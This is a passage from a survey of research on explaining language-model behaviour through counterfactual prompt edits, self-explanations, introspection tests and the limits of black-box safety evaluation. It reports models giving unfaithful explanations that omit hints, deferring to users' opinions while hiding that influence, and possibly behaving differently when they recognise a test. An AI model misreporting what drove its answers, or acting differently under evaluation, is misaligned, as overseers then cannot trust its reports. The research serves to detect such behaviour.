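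These tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could easily miss moderate effects. They also measured how much the answers changed but not in which direction. Suppose a paraphrase and a swap from men to women each change 15 answers in 100. If the paraphrase moves about half of those answers towards more treatment and the rest towards less, while the gender swap moves all 15 towards less, the measured change is the same even though only the gender swap shows a bias.

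A regression that records the direction of each swap can detect this. *Compared to What?* used one to study how Qwen3-32B classified short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability.

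### Edits that remove a property

Someone with an offensive response may want to know what in the prompt would have to change for the offence to disappear. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, start with a classifier that scores each response for a property such as toxicity. The researcher chooses how to summarise the scores of many responses, for example by their average or by the share that are toxic, and sets a threshold. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set E of words or sentences such that

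score(prompt with E replaced) < threshold

and no smaller part of E would be enough. In an example with the old model GPT-2, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" produced stories that were negative on average. Without "horrible", the average was positive, so that word is an explanation if the threshold is an average of zero. Many of the new stories were still negative, however. Under a stricter threshold that allowed almost no negative stories, removing "horrible" would not have counted as an explanation.

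The search first replaces each word separately and keeps as explanations those that bring the score below the threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has five explanations or runs out of time. Goethals and colleagues allow any kind of replacement, but their own search substitutes underscores, which makes it an ablation by the definition used here. The underscores seem to have effects of their own. In one example, a small model, OLMo, wrote news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and a classifier labelled 8 of 10 stories right-leaning. Masking the word "to" reduced this to 1 in 10, although "to" has no political content.

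When the threshold is low, a word can also pass by chance. One prompt about the Confederate flag led OLMo to write toxic text in 6 of 100 responses, and the threshold was 5. If the true rate is 6 percent, masking a word that has no effect will still bring the count below 5 about 28 percent of the time. The prompt has 17 words, so on average nearly five would pass by chance. The five that the search returned had scores of 0 or 1, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Goethals and colleagues had picked the prompts with the most toxic responses out of 1,000. This favours prompts that happened to produce more toxic responses than usual, so the true rate was probably below 6 percent.

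They also tested natural edits. They found the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning stories, relative to how often each word occurred, and collected 100 new headlines that contained many of them. Of OLMo's stories from these headlines, 49.8 percent were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", lowered the figure to 31.4 percent.

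It is unclear how much of this fall depended on choosing those particular words. In a similar test on story prompts, Goethals and colleagues paraphrased the sentences their search had identified, and the average negative sentiment score fell from 0.39 to 0.28. When they paraphrased the same number of random sentences, it fell to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing any sentences, although the random choice included an identified sentence in about a third of cases, which narrows the gap between the two results.

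The search can also fail. If a model writes right-leaning stories whatever the headline, no edit will bring the score below the threshold, and the cause probably lies in the model's training.

### Estimating the effect of a whole concept

A company that uses a model to screen job applications will care less about single words than about concepts such as gender or education, which a text can express in many ways. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each possible verdict on text x, the effect of changing a concept in that text is

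individual effect = f(text with the concept changed) − f(original text)

Averaging over many texts gives the concept's overall effect, but deciding what else should change with the concept is difficult. Suppose men in some population have had longer careers on average, and longer careers lead to better applications. Career length is a mediator, a step through which gender has part of its effect. An edit that changes only the pronouns measures the direct effect of gender, while one that also adjusts career length measures the total effect. A confounder influences both the concept and the outcome. For example, age may affect both education and experience, so an edit that changes education should not change age.

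In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) write equations that state how each concept depends on the others, so they don't have to guess these relations. GPT-4o turns the resulting values into a job application, a medical forum post or an interview with a nurse. To change a concept, they change its value, recompute everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the invented author's details and the text's structure the same, and set the temperature to zero, so that the rest of the text stays as similar as possible. They then give both texts to another model and use the difference in its outputs as the reference for testing explanation methods.

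Asking a language model to edit the original text performed badly. Its average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect, and it put pairs of concept changes in the right order 49 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. The best method, matching, instead searched existing texts for the most similar one with the desired value of the concept and compared the model's outputs for the two. Its error was 0.34, and it ordered pairs correctly 74 percent of the time. Language-model edits had beaten matching in an earlier benchmark where people had written the reference edits, so the ranking of the methods depends on what one means by changing a concept.

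Toker and colleagues also conclude that race, gender and age affect GPT-4o's output unusually little, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid bias. In the job applications, changing race shifted its probabilities by a total of 0.42, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for three models trained on the invented data, in which race does affect the verdict. But in the nurse interviews, changing race shifted GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.72, more than for any of the other four models. Because GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each change, the new wording may also cause some of these shifts.

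Estimates of a concept's effect on an individual question are noisy when the researcher has only a few responses to each version. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) therefore fits one statistical model to a whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If most edits to patients' ages have small effects but one seems to have a large effect based on a few responses, the statistical model moves that estimate towards the others. This makes the estimates steadier but may understate a real exception.

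### CHIVE: an automated search for causes

These methods start with a property or concept that the researcher already suspects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automate the search for both the odd behaviour and its cause. They published their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study writes 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
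2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It then writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent, also running on Opus, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model writes 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about each.
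4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the system discards weak cases.

In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code's randomNum(max, min) function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. Renaming them didn't change the computation, so Gemma had evidently relied on the meaning of the original names. Other edits narrowed the explanation further.

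| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| only max changes, to a | 17% |
| only min changes, to offset | 7% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| the function appears without the surrounding code | 93% |
| a comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| the user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

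The error appears only when the prompt contains both names, or another pair that suggests limits, so the names interact. The agent's report also lists a rejected hypothesis, that Gemma noticed the bug but kept quiet to be helpful. The evidence against it was that the error persisted in 43 percent of responses when the user asked it to look for bugs. But that is half the original rate, so the request clearly mattered, whatever the reason. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, and they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead.

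Such causes are hard to guess in other cases too. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

A full investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude model fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. With Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator, successful investigations cost less than a tenth as much as with Opus.

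Karvonen and colleagues built a test from these results by turning each edit into a claim that it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the claims in between. The false claims are not obviously false, because they come from edits that the agent had chosen to try.

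### How certain a rate from 30 responses is

The standard error of a rate p measured from n independent responses is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

With 30 responses, the standard error is 9 percentage points for a rate of 50 percent and 6 points for a rate of 87 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 95 percent for 26 errors in 30, and from about 1 to 17 percent for 1 in 30. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for rates near 0 and 1. They are far apart, so chance cannot plausibly explain the effect of renaming the parameters. Chance could explain the effect of the comment, since the fall from 87 to 73 percent is 14 points, with a standard error of 10. The fall to 43 percent when the user asked the model to look for bugs is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

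The wide gap between 15 and 50 points prevents most of this noise from producing wrong labels. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the measured change will reach 50 points less than once in a thousand edits. It will exceed 15 points about a quarter of the time, but edits that fall between the two thresholds are dropped from the test rather than mislabelled. The "false" label is less reliable. If an edit really lowers a rate from 80 to 50 percent, the measured change will be 15 points or less about one time in ten, and a correct claim will be labelled false. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues used only 10 responses per version to save money. At that sample size, an edit with no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time would appear to shift it by at least 50 points about 4 percent of the time.

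A result may depend on how the agent worded its edit, and collecting more responses would not reveal this. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had another agent redo each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and kept the roughly 90 percent of claims that held up. They also removed claims whose mechanism was vague or whose edits had changed several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and balancing the number of true and false claims reduced the test from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

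### Predicting the effect of an edit from activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools that read a model's internal activations help to explain its behaviour. A second model, the predictor, received Gemma's conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
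- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
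|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when Opus predicted the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, or when Karvonen and colleagues changed the number of calls or tried to improve how the predictor used the tools.

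The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, a judge model searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for only three claims (0.6 percent). Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to the predictor's estimate raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

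Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the lookup. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimated probability that the edit would matter from 56 to 32 percent.

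The same kinds of tools have done well at finding behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. In those tests, the hidden behaviour often shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so it stands out. But when a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which the predictor already has.

The test has limits that could favour either side. The filters select behaviours with clean, concrete causes, but the tools gave no advantage on the full set of 4,433 claims either. Even that set contains only behaviours that an agent could investigate by editing a prompt. The tools could only read activations, because a tool that could change them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. This rules out tests like swapping Texas for California inside Claude. Karvonen and colleagues did not try circuit tracing,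 which is meant to show the kind of link that the three tools did not reveal.

Perhaps the most important limit is that anyone who can query the model can run the edit and doesn't need a prediction. The test is meant to stand in for cases where no clean edit exists. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model refused to harm someone only because it recognised that it was being tested. Finding out with edits would require rewriting the scenario so that the model finds it realistic, which can be very hard. In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors calls the test fair and its result evidence against the tools, but expects them to be most useful in those harder cases. That remains possible, but nobody can check it in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims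 based on such tools as only suggestive.

They also did not find that the tools were clearly needed to come up with hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

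### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations, each followed by a claim about an edit, and trained them to answer "Yes" or "No". Both models improved substantially on held-out investigations, including some from a different source of prompts. Their AUROCs came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

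The training also carried over to a different task. The models answered questions in prompts that contained a hint, such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed answer, and then said whether they would have answered differently without it. The table gives approximate accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates. The answer would have been different in half of the cases, so always giving the same reply scores 50 percent.

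| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The gains are uneven. After training, Qwen3.5-397B still denied the influence of the user's opinion in 89 percent of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer. Its AUROC improved more than its accuracy, so training improved its ability to distinguish these cases from the others more than its "Yes" and "No" answers show.

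A model could learn this task by using information about its own workings that no outside observer has (privileged access), or by learning general patterns in its behaviour from the examples. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and trained Qwen on the claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access. The question is disputed, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used CHIVE to produce some of its training data, reports an advantage for self-prediction on other tasks.

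Predicting the effect of a given edit is much easier than naming the cause unprompted. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour. When Qwen3.5-397B was asked why it had given an answer, its accuracy at recognising when a hint was responsible rose from 59 to 68 percent after this training, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On the held-back investigations, the new explanations helped weak models to predict the effects of edits but made strong models worse at it. The explanations included confident claims about the effects of specific edits, and many of these claims were wrong.

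## Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's output is to ask the model for one. The model can write out its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can justify the answer afterwards. These self-explanations need no special access and can state a rule that no list of scores could express. But they are more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe what drove the output.

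### Early evidence from planted hints

Researchers showed that models' explanations can be unfaithful by planting hints in questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to explanations that left such hints out and so read like ordinary arguments for the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the models as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed settled in advance.

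Asking a model directly about a hint does not always produce an accurate answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions in which removing a hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. Without special training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases.

Also in 2023, Chen and colleagues tested explanations by whether people could use them to infer a model's answers to related questions. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, inferences from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more useful than a justification written afterwards. To check the measure, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen,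 and the share of correct inferences fell from 83 to 38 percent.

Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative. But their experiment had no comparison group that saw only the model's answer, so it could not show how much of the 80 percent was due to the explanations.

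### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues made that comparison with the normalised gain, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). It is the rise in a predictor's accuracy divided by the largest rise possible. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, it has corrected a net 30 percent of the errors, and the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The same rise from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.90.

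The study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, the first question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The second came from the same dataset and usually described a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. Five predictor models guessed how the tested model would answer the second question, first without seeing its explanation of its first answer and then with it.

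Explanations from all 18 models helped on average. The NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated how predictable two of the models were by sampling many answers from each. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78 percent. The NSG with explanations was 36 percent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

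Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations in these averages, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so gender predicted them better than the stated principle did. A single pair of answers could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

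Explanations were least useful on such moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for questions about diabetes. The other results do not support the idea that misleading explanations generally come from models hiding social biases. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were at least 40 percent more common when the two people differed in education, while differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

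### Why the related questions matter

People may benefit less from a model's explanations than predictor models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations. The researchers derived the questions from earlier ones in seven ways. Three of these each used a different language model to write related questions, without requiring a particular kind of change. The table combines those three.

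| How the new question differs from the original | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote a related question | 53% | 53% |
| It changes an assumption ("If A is not B but C, …") | 36% | 40% |
| It adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaces a key term with a synonym or a broader term | 76% | 80% |
| It changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

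The explanations raised overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, but they raised people's average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Accuracy depended far more on the kind of question, ranging from 36 to 82 percent without explanations.

The participants' notes suggest why explanations often failed to help. When the new question was close to the old one, people expected the same answer and were usually right, so explanations could add little. When the new question changed an important condition, the explanation often didn't mention it. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

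Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Averaged across question types, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. A strong judge can predict more without help, so an explanation can add less. The judges could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60 percent of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with predictor models may therefore overstate how much explanations help people.

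Longer outputs need a different test, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) divides an explanation into separate claims about what the output will contain. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, its summary of another article should include that article's key event and important quotations. Human annotators found that 81 to 89 percent of the expected items appeared in summaries, but only 51 to 59 percent in medical advice.

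The researchers suggest that explanations are more reliable for tasks that depend on skill than on knowledge. But the news and medical tasks also differ in how predictable the outputs are. Almost any news summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted much of its content without an explanation. The study did not compare predictions made with and without explanations. The software that divided the explanations into claims was also less accurate for medicine (57 percent) than for news (96 percent).

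Some researchers choose related questions so that the predictor needs the explanation. Hase and Potts kept only questions that the predictor itself answered differently from the model, so it could not succeed by giving its own answer. Explanations can improve predictions more on these questions than on a random sample. A measured gain therefore depends on the predictor and the questions as well as the explanation, and gains from different studies are not directly comparable.

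### Asking for an edit that would change the answer

A model can show what would reverse its decision instead of explaining the decision in words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on this task. Each model first classified a text, for example by judging whether a film review was positive. It then tried to change its own verdict by editing the text as little as possible, and finally classified the edited version. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the verdict.

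Larger models did much better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, across models from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Larger models also more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

One version of the instructions also had the model identify the main reasons for its verdict before editing those parts of the text. Its edits became smaller and agreed better with the human annotations, but they changed the verdict less often. The less faithful explanations would therefore have scored higher in an evaluation based on human judgement.

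A successful flip is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Turning praise into criticism would change almost any competent classifier's verdict, so a model can succeed this way without knowing anything particular about itself. Comparing its edits with another model's edits of the same reviews would help to distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about reviews. A flip also doesn't show that a smaller edit would have failed. If changing a patient's age from 40 to 90 reverses a diagnosis, age matters, but the threshold could be anywhere between those ages. Still, anyone can check such an explanation by running the edited prompt, which is not true of most explanations in words.

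### Training models to admit what influenced them

Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict their behaviour. They call the method counterfactual simulation training. In the version with hints, it has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and again without it.
2. The simulator reads the hinted question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
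3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The model must also avoid blaming a hint that had no effect. Hase and Potts therefore score the results with a geometric mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

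If a simulator detects 40 percent of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90 percent of the others as uninfluenced, the G-mean is √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60 percent. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

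In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and said she thought it was not. Before training, the model agreed with her and did not give her opinion as a reason. After training, it still deferred to her, but its reasoning stated that it would normally call the act unacceptable and would adapt its answer to her view.

The gain was much smaller when varied related questions replaced the hints, at about 2 points of simulator accuracy, although the two figures use different measures and are not exactly comparable. On two of four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict from earlier answers alone, not from better reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark.

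Training on hints also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent on hints in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 percent on cues against one. This suggests that training teaches models to recognise familiar kinds of influence more than to report influence in general.

Most users see only the final answer, not the reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore asked models to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information they had relied on, or "none". They checked each line by removing the information and sampling four new answers. A user's suggestion counts as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as not influential if the model did not adopt it, or gave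 the same answer in at least three of the runs without it.

Eleven frontier models did poorly, with nine acknowledging only 1 to 31 percent of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues compute a balanced accuracy by averaging the share of influential suggestions a model acknowledges and the share of other suggestions it correctly does not credit. Always giving the same reply scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, and the best of the eleven scored 0.66. User suggestions still changed the answers of all eleven models, although Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models stop falling for hints.

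Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they trained it with final lines from random other examples, its accuracy stayed at 0.50, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. Another version that learned to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final line, so a model can disclose an influence in its reasoning and omit it from the part that users read.

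The score of 0.86 partly reflects easy cases. Models seldom give a wrong answer suggested by the user unless the suggestion influenced them, so a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89. When they do match, the rule cannot distinguish a model that followed the user from one that would have given the same answer anyway. The score on matching answers alone is therefore a better measure of what the model learned, and training still raised it from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B.

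The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from software tools and answers from another AI. Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of information, such as a user's claim of expertise, but almost none to notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at acknowledging tool results (from 0.72 to 0.53), because it learned to name either the user or no source. A company using this method would need training examples of every kind of source its prompts contain.

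### Whether models know something that outsiders cannot

A model that correctly reports what influenced its output may have privileged access to its own workings, or it may only have learned from examples which prompts usually affect it. The difference matters in practice because, in the second case, an outside observer could learn the same patterns and might then explain the model just as well.

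One way to test for privileged access is to compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model given equivalent training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tens of thousands of facts about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same kind and number of facts about the first. Both then predicted properties of the first model's responses to new prompts, such as the second character. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, the advantage should come from something other than the training examples.

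Li and colleagues used a similar design with hints, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and what the new answer would be. The first three rows of the table come from Binder and colleagues, and the last comes from Li and colleagues.

| What the models had to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model with the same training |
|---|---|---|
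| Features of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Qwen3-8B's answer after the removal of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

More training did not close the gap in the first row. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. But the third row shows no advantage, and Karvonen and colleagues also found none when models predicted the effects of edits to real conversations.

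What Binder and colleagues call self-simulation may explain this pattern. When asked about its response to a prompt, a model could work out that response internally and then report a property of it. This is feasible for a single word or letter but not for a long text, and their models failed to predict the length of their responses or the mood of a film review they would write. Self-simulation may also explain the last row. Qwen only has to answer the question to state what it would answer without the hint, whereas Llama has to know which questions Qwen gets wrong. Qwen may therefore do better because it has Qwen's knowledge, without having any insight into how the hint affected it.

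*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related objection. Differences in training data alone may make each of two models better at predicting itself than at predicting the other. Binder and colleagues trained the models in each pair to predict each other, which rules out the explanation that one was just more capable. It doesn't rule out this objection, because a mismatch between the models would make each worse at predicting the other.

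Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that models are better at explaining models similar to themselves. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference labels, and those by Qwen3-8B scored 70. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77, so Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over a closely related model in explaining itself. These explainers also received the target's internal vectors as input, and a model from the same family can probably use them better.

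Mayne and colleagues used a different design that involved no training. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured how much each explanation helped predictors. Self-explanations helped predictors more for all five families, with an advantage in NSG that ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. The advantage was small, since explanations from other families provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit.

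The outsider in this design knows only one of the model's answers, while the outsider in the other design has studied thousands. The results of Mayne and colleagues and of Karvonen and colleagues could therefore both be right, since a model might explain itself better than an outsider who has seen one answer, but no better than one who has studied many. For someone with one response and no budget for experiments, the first comparison is the relevant one, and it slightly favours asking the model itself. A company that can run thousands of edits could train a separate model to predict the effects of other edits.

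The dispute continued through 2026. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, although the ability does not transfer easily between models or tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'. According to the survey, this suggests that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about how language models behave.

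Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of privileged access must also rule out the possibility that the model is relying on clues in the prompt. They re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

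Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations. This test requires information that is not in the prompt, but an altered model may be reporting only that it is in an unusual state. The researchers wrote prompts that pushed four open models towards a concept without directly altering their activations, and the models often reported tampering anyway.

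Even a model that never made this mistake might not be monitoring its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer grew too large could be just as accurate without representing anything about those states. Singh and colleagues conclude that telling such a rule from real self-monitoring will ultimately require evidence about how the model works inside.

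## What inputs and outputs alone cannot settle

A tester who studies a model only from outside may be unable to answer several questions, including whether the model monitors its own states. The test prompts may not include the feature that matters, or the output may depend on inputs that the tester can't see. Different internal processes may also produce the same outputs. Finally, a suspected cause, such as a model's unstated belief that it is in a test, may have no wording that an experimenter could change without changing anything else.

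### Features that rarely appear in tests

Engineers might test a self-driving car almost entirely in dry weather, while a customer in a snowy region drives it through snow on nearly every trip. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this example to ask what testing can reveal about a feature that is rare in tests but common in use. Suppose the feature appears in a fraction ε of test prompts, and the tester draws m prompts at random. The chance that none of them contains it is

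(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm)

If the tester accepts a probability η of missing the feature, solving for m gives

m ≈ ln(1/η) / ε

If a feature appears in one prompt in 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001, η = 0.05), the investigator needs about 300,000. Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't help, because the formula depends on the number of separate prompts. CHIVE, the automated search for causes, samples 30 responses to each prompt, so 300,000 prompts would mean 9 million responses.

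Seeing the feature once may not be enough either. If it changes only one response in ten and the tester samples one response per prompt, the tester needs about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a changed response. Someone then has to notice that the response is odd and run more experiments to find out why.

Srivastava also proves a lower bound on how wrong a tester's estimate of harm can be. Let δ be the share of prompts in real use that contain the feature, and let L be the amount by which the feature raises the average harm of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now imagine two models that behave identically whenever the feature is absent. When it is present, one of them stays harmless and the other does harm. If the feature never comes up in the test, both models give the tester the same outputs, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their true levels of harm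 differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both. For at least one of the models, the average error must be at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

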